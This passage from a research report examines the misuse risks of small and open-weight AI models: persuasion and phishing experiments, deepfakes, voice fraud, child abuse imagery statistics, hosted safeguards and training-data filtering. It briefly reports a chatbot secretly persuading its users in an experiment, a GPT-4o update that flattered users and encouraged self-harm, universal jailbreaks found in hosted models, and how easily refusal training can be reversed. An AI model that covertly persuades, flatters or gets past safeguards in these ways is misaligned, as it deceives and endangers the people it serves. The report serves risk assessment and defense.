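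In *Engineered Persuasion*, Francia, Hansen and colleagues (2026) showed 180 US workers simulated phishing emails with four levels of detail about their jobs. Each extra level made the emails 2.4 points more convincing on a 100-point scale and raised by 28 percent the odds that people said they would click, so the odds roughly doubled from the lowest level to the highest. But wrong or vague details made people suspicious. The participants knew the emails were fake and only stated what they would do, so the study is better evidence about what makes an email believable than about how many people would fall for it.

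Personal details therefore seem to matter more in phishing than in politics. A likely reason is that people judge a political argument largely by its content, but an unexpected email by whether it fits their work and contacts. This suits small models, which only have to write a short, ordinary message around details that someone else supplies.

None of these experiments measured stolen money. After a click, a victim usually still has to enter a password or approve a payment, and the employer's security may stop the attack. Statistics on real attacks also leave the harm from AI-written phishing unclear. Puri cites a security company's report that phishing incidents rose by 1,265 percent between October 2022 and September 2023, just as AI chatbots became popular. The timing suggests that chatbots contributed, but attackers rarely reveal which model they used, if any. Francia and colleagues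 warn that methods of counting phishing differ too much between industry reports to show whether attacks are becoming more targeted.

### Reaching people

In all the political experiments, researchers paid people to take part. This is a major weakness because anyone who runs a model at home has to find an audience first.

Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested what happens when people use a chatbot for their own purposes. They built one and recruited 3,160 people, who used it for four weeks before the experiment began. For the next eight weeks, one group's chatbot argued against the user's view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject fitted the conversation. The other participants used an ordinary chatbot. At the end, a chatbot openly tried to persuade some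 of them in a single conversation.

Eight weeks of covert persuasion moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations, while the single open conversation moved them by 0.36. On a yes-or-no question about paying everyone $1,500 a month, the covert shift came to about 1 percentage point, which was too small to distinguish from chance, and the open shift came to about 21 points.

The covert chatbot rarely had an opening to raise basic income, and did so in only about 3.4 percent of conversations. After five weeks, two-thirds of the group had never encountered the subject, so the researchers added an economics news story and suggested topics to create more openings. Even then, 40 percent of the group never encountered it. The researchers estimated that receiving at least one persuasive message moved participants by only 0.068 standard deviations. A passing remark about basic income had less room for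 evidence than a full conversation on the subject.

Timing partly explains the tenfold difference between the two methods. Velez and colleagues measured the effect of the open conversation immediately, while the effects of most of the covert messages had days or weeks to fade. If the open conversation's effect faded as GPT-4o's did in the *Science* study, it would fall to about 0.13 to 0.15 standard deviations after a month, still around four times the covert effect.

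Participants also rated the covertly persuasive chatbot as more biased and were less willing to keep using it or recommend it to a friend, so a company that tried harder to persuade its users would be easier to catch.

This experiment imitates a company that secretly changes a popular chatbot. Someone with a small model on a home computer is in a weaker position because they have no users. They need social media accounts, advertising, a mailing list or some other way to start conversations. Few people seek such conversations, either. Velez and colleagues cite an analysis by Anthropic that found only about 0.5 percent of US conversations with Claude in late September 2026 concerned elections or voting, even though the midterm elections were weeks away. People who discuss politics with chatbots are probably more politically engaged than average, and their views tend to be the hardest to change.

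A simple formula shows how much reach matters:

people persuaded = people reached × share who have a conversation × share persuaded × share of the effect that lasts

Suppose a campaign's posts reach a million people and 0.5 percent of them have a full conversation with the model. If the conversation wins over 21 percent of those people, and 40 percent of the effect lasts for a month, the campaign will have 420 more supporters at the end of that month. A model two-thirds as persuasive would gain it 280. Post-training made roughly that much difference to Llama 3.1 8B. If twice as many people talked to the more persuasive model, the campaign would gain 840. The 0.5 percent is only an assumption, but the calculation shows that a more persuasive model adds few supporters if few people talk to it.

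Inexpensive hardware provides enough computing power for automated persuasion. The memory-bandwidth calculation for gaming cards implies that an 8-billion-parameter model at 4 bits could generate up to 250 tokens a second, far faster than one person can read. Puri estimated that a few thousand dollars' worth of used hardware could supply the computing for any of the harmful campaigns he studied, including one modeled on automated disinformation around the Brexit referendum.

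Competing messages would reduce the effect further. Participants in these experiments heard one side without an immediate reply from the other. During an election, voters also hear from opponents, journalists and friends, and both sides can use AI. One side's messages might cancel out much of the other's gain.

There are still reasons not to dismiss the risk. Text generation can help with distribution, since a model that writes varied, natural posts can make a network of fake accounts look more like real people. Such networks are among the places where Hughes and colleagues saw AI's clearest effects on crime. A very small shift can also decide a close election. And people are using chatbots in more and more of their daily lives, which gives persuasive systems more opportunities to influence them.

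### Influence operations that run their own models

An influence operation is an organized, usually covert attempt to sway public opinion, often by a government. Many known operations that used AI relied on hosted models. OpenAI has confirmed that several state-backed groups used its models in covert campaigns, as Hackenburg and colleagues note in their single-message study. Operations that run their own models are harder to detect, so hosted models are probably less common among all AI-assisted operations than among the known ones.

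Recorded Future, a threat intelligence company, reported in 2025 that CopyCop, a Russian network of fake news websites, had begun running its own versions of Meta's Llama 3 models instead of relying on Western AI services. Some Llama 3 models fit on a laptop and others need a server, and an operation with state support can afford either. The case shows that propagandists value independence from AI companies, but not that they need small models or that the articles changed many minds.

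### Correcting false beliefs and other good uses

The same persuasive skill can help people give up false beliefs. Across nine trials that Velez and colleagues cite, conversations with AI reduced belief in conspiracy theories by an average of 0.45 standard deviations. Like the political experiments, these trials measured what happens once a conversation takes place, but people deeply attached to a conspiracy theory may not seek out a chatbot that disagrees with them.

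A local model could have such conversations in private, which might appeal to someone with an embarrassing health worry. But accuracy matters more in these conversations than in manipulation. A model that gets more than 30 percent of its claims wrong could replace one false belief with another unless it can consult reliable documents.

Charities and campaigns can use persuasive models openly to win support, as the petition experiments show. Employers can use AI-written phishing emails to train staff, and models can help detect real ones. In *Evaluating Large Language Models' Ability to Automate Spear Phishing*, Claude 3.5 Sonnet classified 381 emails with 97 percent accuracy and did not flag any legitimate email as phishing.

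### What small models add

Small models add little risk when used to write single political messages. People can already write equally persuasive messages, hosted models can produce them in large numbers, and the main difficulty is getting anyone to read them. Someone who runs a small model mainly avoids paying a writer and risking a ban from a hosted service.

Conversations could add more, because no propagandist can afford to pay people to hold millions of nine-minute chats. A small model makes this affordable, but so do hosted models and large open-weight ones, and the strongest hosted models are more persuasive. The advantage of a small model is that no company can see or stop its conversations. Its owner still has to get people to talk to it, and social media platforms can remove the accounts it uses.

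The added risk is probably greatest in fraud, because scammers don't need to reach a large share of the public or overcome an opposing campaign. A single successful email to a company's finance department can bring in a lot of money. The FBI put losses from business email scams at $2.9 billion in 2023, according to Puri. Scammers can also combine messages with other tricks, such as a cloned voice on the phone.

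Even in fraud, most of the added risk comes from language models in general, since hosted models can also write personalized phishing emails for almost nothing. A scammer who runs a small model at home mostly gains secrecy. Whether that secrecy leads to more successful fraud depends on how often providers now catch scammers and how easily those caught can open another account.

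## Synthetic images, voices and video

Convincing image and voice generators were small from the start, so people could run them at home before they could run a capable language model. StyleGAN2, a 2020 model with about 30 million parameters, generated faces that many people took for photographs. Stable Diffusion, the first widely used open-weight text-to-image model, had about a billion parameters and ran on ordinary gaming graphics cards in August 2022, three months before ChatGPT appeared. Misuse of local media models therefore has a longer record than misuse of small language models, and it has many known victims.

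Media generators can be small because their task is narrow. A model that generates faces doesn't need historical knowledge or the ability to plan a sequence of actions. Its mistakes don't compound as an agent's do, and a user can generate twenty pictures and keep only the best one. Viewers also rarely look closely at a picture that fits what they expect.

### How the generators work

StyleGAN2 is a generative adversarial network (GAN). Developers train a GAN as two competing networks, one that makes images and one that learns to distinguish them from real photographs. After training, they keep the first network, which turns random numbers into an image in a single pass. GANs are fast, but they work best on one kind of subject, such as faces.

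Most newer image generators use diffusion. During training, the developer's software mixes each photograph with random noise:

noisy image = √a × original image + √(1 − a) × noise

The picture is almost clean when a is close to 1 and almost pure noise when a is close to 0. The network receives the noisy image with a description of the original and learns to estimate the noise. To make a new image, the network starts from pure noise and removes a little at a time, guided by the user's description.

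The original Stable Diffusion did this to a compressed version of the image, because doing it to every pixel would be slow. A separate network then expanded the result. A color image of 512 by 512 pixels contains 786,432 numbers, and the compressed version has 16,384, which is 48 times fewer. Developers have since used distillation to reduce the number of steps from dozens to a handful, and quantization to save memory.

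Many speech generators work in two stages. One network turns text into a description of how the sound should change over time, and another turns that description into a sound wave. The second network can have fewer than ten million parameters. VibeVoice, an open speech model that Microsoft released in 2025, combines a language model with diffusion. The language model keeps track of the text and who is speaking, and the diffusion part fills in the acoustic detail. According to the *VibeVoice Technical Report*, the model can produce 90 minutes of conversation between up to four speakers. It does this by compressing speech to 7.5 frames a second, so 90 minutes takes up only 40,500 frames.

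Video needs far more computing than still images. A five-second clip at 24 frames a second has 120 images, and the model has to process them together so that a face or a room stays the same throughout. Shykula, Yermakov and colleagues (2026), in *DF26*, timed three open-weight video models on the same type of data-center chip. Generating five seconds of video took about 33 minutes with a model from July 2025, 12 minutes with one from November 2025 and 3 minutes with a distilled model from March 2026. The models differ in size and design, so these times are only a rough guide to the rate of progress.

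The chip in those tests had 141 gigabytes of memory, more than four times as much as the top gaming card. Some open-weight video models are still small enough for a gaming card, including the one from November 2025, which has about 8 billion parameters. On a home computer, it would take longer to generate video, and the quality might be lower. Local video generation is therefore newer and more limited than local image or speech generation.

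### Can people tell?

Early studies found that people were only a little better than chance at telling synthetic media from real media. Bray and colleagues (2023) showed 280 people 20 faces each, some real and some made by StyleGAN2, and about 60 percent of the answers were correct. Warren and colleagues (2024) played real and synthetic speech to 1,200 people. Puri reports that listeners recognized about 60 percent of the synthetic recordings in a collection made with lightweight open models. They did better on the study's other recordings, with an overall accuracy of 73 percent.

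Guo, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *From GAN-Based Models to GPT-5*, found that images from newer models are not harder to spot. They assigned each of 524 people to one of five face generators. Participants judged ten single images and picked out the real photograph in ten pairs, with the two tasks mixed together. The table gives average accuracy before any training in what to look for.

| Generator | Year | Access | Single images | Pairs |
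|---|---|---|---|---|
| StyleGAN2 | 2020 | open-weight | 57% | 62% |
| StyleGAN3 | 2021 | open-weight | 65% | 67% |
| GRAM-HD | 2023 | open-weight | 72% | 79% |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large | 2024 | open-weight | 89% | 95% |
| GPT-5's image generator | 2025 | hosted | 78% | 85% |

Guo and colleagues attribute the pattern to style. The two newest generators often produced people who looked too perfect, which viewers notice at once, while the GANs' flaws were in small details such as earrings and skin texture. The study's design probably also helped participants with the newer models. The real photographs came from the collection that developers normally use to train StyleGAN models, so StyleGAN's fakes resembled them in framing and lighting. The researchers also left the generators' output unretouched.

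Someone who wants to deceive people can generate many images and use only the most convincing. *We are not able to identify AI-generated images* (Pavão, 2025) tested carefully selected pictures from a hosted generator, mixed with real photographs, and its 165 participants were right 54 percent of the time. *Can You Trust What You See?* (2026) also cites a study of everyday scenes in which people were worse at spotting images from more advanced models. Whether images from newer models are harder to spot therefore seems to depend on the subject and on how carefully the images are chosen.

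Practice can help people spot synthetic images if it matches the generator, but someone who sees a suspicious picture online seldom knows which model made it. In Guo's study, short training on GPT-5's typical flaws raised accuracy on single images from 82 to 94 percent. General training on all five generators lowered accuracy for Stable Diffusion from 88 to 81 percent. The researchers retested 342 of the participants five months later and found no significant decline.

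#### Video and voices

Shykula and colleagues asked an estimated 118 students, mostly from technical universities, to judge whether muted five-second videos of people speaking were real or fake. Half were fake. The students correctly identified 52.6 percent of the fakes from the seven newest generators and 76.0 percent of the matching real videos.

The students were poor at telling fake videos from real ones but clearly better than guessing, although the study's title says that people can no longer tell the difference. The paper describes the 52.6 percent of fakes they caught as barely above chance, which is misleading because the students tended to answer "real". They called only 24 percent of the real videos fake, so if they had been unable to tell the difference, they would have caught only about 24 percent of the fakes. With equal numbers of real and fake videos, their overall accuracy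 was about 64 percent.

The title is accurate for one open-weight model, though. When the distilled model from March 2026 started from a frame of real video, students identified only 25.2 percent of its clips as fake, nearly the same rate at which they mistook real videos for fakes. The real frame supplies a face, room and lighting, which the model has to keep convincing for only five seconds.

Open-weight models did well in this study even without that advantage. Students caught about 47 percent of the clips that open-weight models made from written descriptions alone, compared with 65 percent for hosted models. The two sets were not fully matched, because only the open-weight set included official statements, such as a politician at a podium, which the hosted platform's terms restricted. Still, the results give no sign that hosted video models were better at fooling people.

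Scam calls may be harder still to judge. In *Can You Tell It's AI?* (2026), participants listened to scam recordings in human and AI voices and classified only 37.5 percent correctly. A result below 50 percent suggests that some recordings misled listeners, and with 16 clips per person, a few of these could lower the average. A separate analysis found almost no ability to tell the two kinds of voice apart. The 40.9 percent of participants who had taken part in cybersecurity awareness programs still misjudged 9.6 of the 16 clips on average. *Is it Cake or is it AI?* (2026), a systematic review, includes another study that found people poorly equipped to identify AI voices.

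Participants in all these experiments were told to look or listen for fakes, whereas scammers give their targets no such warning. But the experiments measure whether a fake seems genuine, and a fraud can fail even when it does. For example, a person who gets a strange call supposedly from a relative can hang up and ring the relative back.

### Sexual images made without consent

*Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt, 2025), from the Oxford Internet Institute, gives the best count of models made to depict particular people. It reports almost 35,000 modified versions of open image models that users had published online and that could generate pictures of an identifiable person. People downloaded them nearly 15 million times between November 2022 and the end of 2024. Users uploaded almost 2,400 new ones in December 2024 alone.

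Of about 2,000 models the researchers examined in more detail, 96 percent depicted women, and nothing indicated that any of the people depicted had consented to this. Most of the popular models depicted actresses and musicians, but one target had fewer than 10,000 followers on social media.

Relatively few people supplied these models. About half of the 2,804 uploaders had shared only one, while a single user had uploaded 975. Hawkins and colleagues suggest that banning the most active uploaders would reduce the supply. Banning them would be much easier than finding millions of people who had already downloaded a file.

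The count does not measure how many sexual images people made. Many of the models had labels that suggested sexual use, but the sites' rules gave uploaders a reason to hide that use, and some downloaders may have wanted harmless pictures. One model can also produce an unlimited number of images. Hawkins and colleagues note that statistics on the images themselves are unlikely to become available, because people generate them on their own machines. The count also leaves out models that people made for themselves or shared in private groups.

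Surveys of young people suggest the harm extends well beyond celebrities. Hawkins and colleagues cite one in which 15 percent of US high school students had heard of a sexual deepfake of someone connected with their school. In another, 13 percent of British teenagers had some experience of such images. Neither figure shows what kind of model made the images.

### AI-generated child sexual abuse material

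The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British charity that finds child sexual abuse material and works to remove it from the internet, publishes the most regular figures on AI-generated material of this kind. It identified 8,029 realistic AI-generated images and videos in 2025, 14 percent more than in 2024, according to IWF's *‘Dangerous’ AI child sexual abuse reaches record high* (2026). The number of videos rose from 13 in 2024 to 3,443 in 2025.

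These totals imply that still images fell in 2025, from about 7,030 to about 4,590. bdnews24.com reported in *AI-generated child sexual abuse images in first half of 2026* (2026) that IWF assessed 6,310 AI-generated images in those six months, 40 percent more than in all of 2025. Because 2025 was a low year, the 40 percent overstates the longer trend. But the six-month total is close to that for all of 2024, so the increase is more than a return to the 2024 level.

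AI-generated material still appears in only a small share of the child sexual abuse reports IWF handles. IWF received 491 reports containing it in 2025, up from 193 the year before (IWF, *Reports of AI-generated child sexual abuse imagery soar by 154%*, 2026). It confirmed 312,030 reports of abuse material of all kinds, up from 291,730 (The Star, *AI used to generate thousands more child abuse videos in 2025*, 2026). The AI reports therefore made up about 0.16 percent of the total and about 1.5 percent of its increase.

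Each image can depict a real child, so even a small share can involve serious harm. IWF counts only what its analysts find and recognize as AI-generated. Its totals can rise because analysts search more or because one site holds a large collection. They can also miss material that looks like a photograph or never leaves a private computer.

In the first half of 2026, IWF acted on 268 reports from British under-18s who believed that someone had faked a sexual image of them, compared with 221 in all of 2025, according to IWF's *Hundreds of British under-18s reporting nude or sexual imagery of themselves*. The CADE Project's *Reports of fake sexual images involving children rise in the UK* describes the images as faked or digitally manipulated, so some may have been made with ordinary photo editing rather than AI.

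### Fraud with cloned voices

In 2025, Americans filed 22,364 complaints with the FBI about internet crimes involving AI and reported losing $893 million, or about $40,000 per complaint. Older adults lost $352 million of that, according to AARP, an organization for older Americans. The AI-linked losses were about 4 percent of the $20.9 billion that people lost to internet crime overall, as SecureWorld's *FBI* (2026) reported.

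Cloned voices account for an unknown part of the $893 million, because the figure also covers chatbots, fake profiles and video. About 71 percent came from investment fraud, in which criminals use AI to write to victims over weeks or months and to fake celebrity endorsements. Victims lost just over $5 million to "distress scams", in which a caller imitates a relative in an emergency.

Criminals also use voice cloning in other frauds. They follow up a fake email from a company's finance director with a call in the director's voice, and job applicants disguise their voices in online interviews. Businesses reported about $30 million in losses from AI-assisted email scams, about 1 percent of all losses to email scams. In a single case in 2024, the engineering firm Arup lost about $25 million after an employee joined a video call with what seemed to be senior colleagues.

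The official figures are probably too low because they depend on victims noticing the AI, and the detection experiments suggest many would not. But victims can also mistake a human impersonator for AI, especially over a bad phone line. Surveys have the same problem. Puri cites one by the security company McAfee in which a quarter of US adults said they had experienced an AI voice scam or knew someone who had, but few of them could have confirmed that the voice was synthetic.

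None of these figures shows whether the scammers used local models. As Puri notes, reports of attacks rarely identify the model, and a victim usually cannot find out.

### Harms from local models and from hosted apps

The evidence for misuse of local models is strongest for sexual images, because people have downloaded so many models that depict real individuals. But a download does not prove local use, since someone can run the file on a rented server.

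Hosted services have also caused harm on a large scale. In January 2026, users of Grok, the chatbot built into the social network X, used it to turn ordinary photographs of women into sexualized images. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated that Grok had produced about three million sexualized images in eleven days. Grok's owner then restricted the feature, which no company could have done for copies on private computers. But as a hosted service, Grok reached people who would never have installed a model.

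Many apps fall between the two. Puri traces one of the first apps for faking nude pictures, from 2019, to a lightweight image model that ran on ordinary hardware. Its users didn't need to know anything about models. An operator can also put a free open-weight model behind a website or messaging bot and charge for each picture. A teenager who uses the site is using a hosted app, but the app runs on a model that the model's developer can't withdraw. If authorities shut down the site, the operator can start another with the same model file.

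Statistics that only separated local from hosted models would therefore miss part of what open-weight models contribute, and the FBI and IWF totals don't separate the two at all.

### What Microsoft's withdrawal of VibeVoice achieved

Microsoft released the VibeVoice speech model on 25 August 2025 as a research tool. It removed the code 11 days later because people had used it "in ways inconsistent with the stated intent", according to Microsoft's *VibeVoice* (2025). The company did not say how they had used it. In an earlier notice, Microsoft (2025) said the code would stay offline "until we are confident that out-of-scope use is no longer possible".

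No developer can meet that standard for a model already on other people's computers. Outsiders had copied the code and put it back online. The removal also did not cover the weights of the 1.5-billion-parameter version, which Microsoft's page still listed in May 2026. That version needs only about 3 gigabytes of memory at 16 bits per parameter, so almost any recent laptop could hold it.

The withdrawal may have put off some casual users, because Microsoft no longer helped new users to run the model or lent its name to the code. It also changed Microsoft's next release, a smaller speech model that came out in December 2025 with a fixed set of voices. Anyone who wanted a custom voice was asked to contact the company. Microsoft could have imposed that restriction in August, when it still controlled every copy.

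Nobody has published figures on how many people misused VibeVoice before or after the withdrawal, so the withdrawal's effect on fraud is unknown. It was probably small, since people who wanted to clone voices could use other open models and hosted services.

### Election deepfakes

Before the many elections of 2024, commentators often warned that deepfakes could decide the result. A common example was Slovakia, where a fake recording of the party leader Michal Šimečka discussing how to rig the vote spread two days before the 2023 election, which his party lost. De Nadal and Jančárik (2024) argued in the *Harvard Kennedy School Misinformation Review* that the recording was a poor explanation for the defeat. Slovak voters already had little trust in institutions, and prominent politicians had been spreading false stories without AI.

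Reviews after the 2024 elections mostly found that AI-generated content had played a smaller role than people had feared. The Alan Turing Institute counted 27 pieces of AI-generated content that went viral during the British, French and European Parliament elections, and found no evidence that they had changed a result. Meta reported that AI content about elections, politics and social topics made up less than 1 percent of the misinformation that fact-checkers had rated on its platforms during major elections that year. Meta has an interest in reporting a low figure, and its fact-checkers see only some of what people share.

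Kapoor and Narayanan, who write AI Snake Oil, examined 78 uses of AI in elections around the world. Half were not meant to deceive, such as when candidates used AI to translate their own speeches. Most of the deceptive items would have been cheap to make without AI, by editing real footage or using a false caption.

In the best-known American case, New Hampshire voters received calls in January 2024 that imitated President Biden's voice and told them not to vote in the primary. The caller had used a commercial hosted service rather than a local model, and the service suspended the account after the calls became public.

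These reviews are good evidence that deepfakes did not transform the 2024 elections. They are weaker evidence about later elections, because every video model in the DF26 study came out after the 2024 elections. Researchers also can't see most private messages, and would find it very hard to detect whether a deepfake had moved a few thousand votes in a close race. Deepfakes can also do indirect damage by making genuine recordings easier to dismiss. The students in DF26 thought about a quarter of the real videos were fake.

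### The marginal risk of local media models

In 2024, Kapoor and colleagues judged the marginal risk of open models to be considerable for sexual images, and later evidence supports that judgment. The Oxford count shows that models made to depict specific people are common and widely downloaded. However, the Grok case shows that hosted services can do the same damage when their safeguards are weak. When a provider does restrict its service, determined users can switch to local models, which undoes part of the benefit.

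The contrast between hosted and local models is even stronger for child sexual abuse material. Established hosted providers have strong reasons to block requests for it and can report the people who make them, while nobody monitors a private machine. Local models therefore probably add significantly to the risk, though the published totals can't show by how much.

Local models add less risk for voice fraud, because hosted services can also clone voices and human impersonators ran family-emergency scams long before voice cloning was available. As with phishing, a local model mainly gives the scammer secrecy, which matters more to an organized group that makes thousands of calls than to someone who makes a few. If better checks made hosted cloning services harder to abuse, local models would add more risk.

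Local models added little to election deception in 2024, when false captions and edited footage worked about as well and hosted tools were easy to use. Video could change this, because a convincing clip of a candidate at a podium is harder to make by older methods and hosted platforms' terms may forbid it. The open-weight models in DF26 could make official-looking scenes, but they ran on data-center chips. How convincing their output would be on a gaming card has not been tested.

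Small size matters more in all these cases than it does for hacking or persuasion. Someone who wants to misuse a language model can usually get better results by renting a server to run a larger one. For images and speech, a home computer is already enough, so they have little reason to rent a server and leave a record. Each new image or speech model may also add little risk, because capable ones are already in circulation and nobody can recall them.

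## Safeguards that depend on the developer or host

The company that runs a hosted model provides most of the safeguards against its misuse, and nearly all of them disappear when someone runs a model on private hardware. Developers of open-weight models can still take precautions before release. The most durable so far is leaving dangerous specialist knowledge out of the training data, but this works less well for the skills used in malicious code, persuasion and synthetic media.

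### Controls around a hosted model

Providers of hosted models combine several controls. Each one depends on something that the provider loses when the weights are on someone else's machine.

| Control | What it requires | Why it ends on private hardware |
|---|---|---|
| Identity checks | A sign-up step that every user has to pass | People can copy the weights from anyone who has them |
| Usage monitoring | Requests that pass through the provider's servers | Requests never leave the owner's machine |
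| Input and output classifiers | Control of the software around the model | The owner decides which software to run |
| Account bans | An account to close | The model runs without an account |
| Patches | A single copy that the provider can change | Owners can keep the old version |
| Withdrawal | The power to switch the model off | Existing copies go on working |

Identity checks let a provider reserve sensitive abilities for people it has reason to trust, such as security professionals. Monitoring lets it notice harmful projects whose individual requests look innocent. In *Mitigating Cyber Risk in the Age of Open-Weight LLMs*, De Gregorio (2025) writes that attacks become harder to trace when the model runs locally, because no provider has a record of them. Running a model locally also removes the provider's limits on how many requests a customer can send.

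Classifiers are separate models, one that screens each request before it reaches the main model and another that screens each answer before the user sees it. They produced nearly all of the hosted models' refusals in the CyberDualEval tests. A developer can publish its classifiers alongside the weights, but the owner of a private copy doesn't have to use them.

*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* illustrates patches and withdrawal by contrasting two OpenAI models. In April 2025, OpenAI updated the hosted model GPT-4o, and outside testers found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI restored the previous version. It could not do the same for gpt-oss-120B, an open-weight model with more than 3 million downloads a month.

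Companies that rent out access to open-weight models can apply most of these controls to their customers, but a customer who loses access can try another host or buy a graphics card and run the model themselves. Sites that distribute models can delete ones that break their rules, but they carry so many models that they struggle to find every violation.

### Hosted safeguards fail too

A jailbreak is a way of wording requests that gets a model to do what its developer trained it to refuse, and a universal jailbreak works for many kinds of request. The nonprofit FAR.AI found hundreds of universal jailbreaks in two hosted models, xAI's Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Identity checks and bans are also imperfect, because people can give false details or open new accounts.

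A provider can repair such failures for every user at once, though how much harm this prevents depends on how quickly the provider acts. Grok's owner restricted its image feature only after the damage was widespread, but the restriction then applied to all users. When testers find a flaw in an open-weight model, the developer can publish a better version, but people who benefit from the flaw have no reason to switch.

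Central control also has a drawback, because users of a hosted model can't decline a faulty update like the one to GPT-4o. A developer can't force an update onto a local copy, which protects its user from faulty updates but also lets criminals avoid updates that improve safeguards.

### Refusal training

Refusal training changes a model's weights, so it remains when people download the model. But AISI notes that someone who has the weights can often reverse it easily.

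Some leading open-weight models refuse very little in the first place. SaferAI, another nonprofit, gave GLM-5.2 a set of hacking and dual-use biology tasks, and it refused none of them, The Next Web reports. Claude Opus 4.7 refused so consistently that SaferAI couldn't finish the hacking test. Some of those refusals may have come from Anthropic's classifiers rather than the model itself, so the contrast doesn't show how well each company trained its model to refuse. British and American government testers found that the safeguards in Moonshot's Kimi K3 did not stop it from trying to develop exploits, according to TechInformed.

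Refusal training is still worth doing because many people run a model without altering it, and apps built on an unaltered model keep its refusals. A teenager who asks for something cruel on impulse may give up when the model refuses. But refusal training offers little protection against someone who has a plan and some technical knowledge.

A model that reliably refuses harmful requests still contains the knowledge needed to answer them. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) describes a capability as extremely hard to remove once a model has acquired it in the main training run. Several research groups have therefore tried to prevent models from acquiring dangerous capabilities in the first place.

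### Leaving knowledge out of the training data

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several language models from scratch. Each has 6.9 billion parameters, which makes it small enough to run on a laptop. They trained one on an ordinary collection of text. For the others, they first removed documents about areas of biology that could help someone cause serious harm.

There were hundreds of millions of documents, too many to read closely, so the researchers filtered them in two stages. Simple software first searched every document for listed technical terms. More than 90 percent contained too few to need further review, and a small classifier judged the rest. Filtering used less than 1 percent of the computing used to train the model. A stricter version skipped the classifier and discarded every document flagged in the first stage. This removed about 8 percent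 of the documents in the main training run, many of them harmless.

The filtered models knew much less about the removed subjects and did no better than chance on the harder of two tests. Their scores for general knowledge, common sense and reading did not drop noticeably.

The knowledge was also hard to put back. The researchers trained the filtered models on text about the missing subjects for up to 10,000 steps (small adjustments to the weights), and the models still knew less than the unfiltered one. Earlier defenses, which developers apply after the main training run, had failed after less than a tenth as much training. Some of them also wore off when the researchers trained the model on unrelated encyclopedia text, which did not affect the filtered models. A business might innocently do similar training when it adapts a model to its own documents.

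But a model can use information that it never learned. The researchers wrote 1,000 questions and supplied a passage containing the answer to each one. Given these passages, the filtered models did well. A model that can search the web may therefore find and use what the filtering removed. O'Brien and colleagues point out that in such cases the model adds little, since a person could run the same search. That is true of a single fact, but a model might save a beginner time by finding and combining many sources. *Open Technical Problems* suggests comparing how well models with and without the relevant knowledge handle realistic tasks when both can search, which nobody seems to have done with large models.

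The experiment has other limits. The researchers stopped training their models early, so these were weaker than other models of the same size, and the tests measured knowledge through multiple-choice questions rather than practical work. A more capable model might infer some of the missing knowledge from harmless text. Filtering has also failed at least once in practice. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* cites a study that found the filtering applied to OpenAI's gpt-oss ineffective. The difference between the two results is hard to explain because developers rarely disclose how much text they removed or how they chose it.

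Small models store fewer rare facts than large ones, so they may already lack much of what filtering the training data would remove. Filtering therefore probably changes a small model's abilities less than a large one's. In either case, a search tool can supply the missing facts.

### Moonshot's attempt to limit hacking skill

In October 2026, Moonshot tried a similar approach on a much larger model and a different skill. While developing Kimi K3.1 Pro, the company noticed the model getting steadily better at exploiting software flaws. Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, reports that Moonshot traced this to security material in a late stage of general training and security exercises among the post-training tasks. It removed both from the training of the version meant for open release and kept the ordinary coding tasks.

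Moonshot also trained a version without the cuts, which makes this an unusually informative test. Both versions tried to write working attacks for recently disclosed flaws in software such as the Linux kernel, with three attempts at each task. The unfiltered version solved 90.5 percent and the released one 81 percent. The previous model, Kimi K3, had solved 33.3 percent, according to Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*. The share of the improvement that filtering prevented was therefore:

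(90.5 − 81.0) / (90.5 − 33.3) = 9.5 / 57.2 ≈ 17 percent

The cuts doubled the share of tasks the model failed, from 9.5 to 19 percent, but left it far more capable than its predecessor. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, another open-weight model, scored 85.7 percent on the same test, so attackers already had a slightly better option. In December, AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reported that the filtered model matched a leading hosted model from June on new simulated networks.

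Much of the skill probably survived because the model kept training on ordinary programming. The filter was also applied late. K3.1 Pro is a further-trained version of K3, as Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* explains, so it inherited whatever K3 had learned. O'Brien and colleagues, by contrast, filtered their training data from the start. Nobody has published a comparable test of a coding model that was never trained on security material.

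Moonshot's stated aim was to avoid advancing what attackers can do, not to make the model harmless, and it says K3.1 Pro remains behind hosted models that had been public for at least three months. It also argues that defenders need capable open models, for instance to check old code that rarely gets a security review. The cuts may have been sufficient to meet Moonshot's aim, but that standard is relative to hosted models. It permits any level of hacking skill that a hosted model reached first, and attackers can use that skill against organizations that have not yet prepared.

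Kimi K3.1 Pro, at nearly 3 trillion parameters, is too large for any home computer. The result still matters for small models because developers can filter data for a model of any size and often train small models on the outputs of large ones. A student model may then inherit its teacher's gaps. The Decoder speculates that this could explain why K3 was weak at hacking despite its strong general scores. A US official had accused Moonshot of training K3 on outputs from an Anthropic model, and Anthropic's classifiers block requests for advanced hacking, so those outputs would contain few examples of it. Even if this explanation is correct, the unfiltered K3.1 Pro shows that a developer can close such a gap within a few months through its own training.

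### Why some skills are hard to filter out

Filtering works best when a dangerous ability depends on precise facts that appear in relatively few documents and that most users never need. For example, a filter can remove specialist biology without preventing the model from writing letters or solving equations. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) finds that filtering seems more effective for broad domains of knowledge than for narrower behaviors. Attempts to remove only a niche topic within a science have been less successful, possibly because related material reveals the topic, so the filter apparently has to cover the whole specialist field.

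Filtering training data may affect a model's behavior differently from its knowledge. Two research groups filtered toxic and other harmful text from training data and found that the resulting models, after safety training, were sometimes easier to manipulate than unfiltered ones. One explanation is that a model has to have seen harmful language to recognize and refuse it. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that this applies to general tendencies that don't require precise knowledge, such as rudeness or willingness to help with a crime. Their hypothesis fits both sets of results.

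The three kinds of misuse that small models are best known for all overlap heavily with ordinary ability:

- Malicious code mostly consists of normal programming. A filter can remove exploits and security exercises, but Moonshot's result suggests that a model that is good at programming can work out much of the rest.
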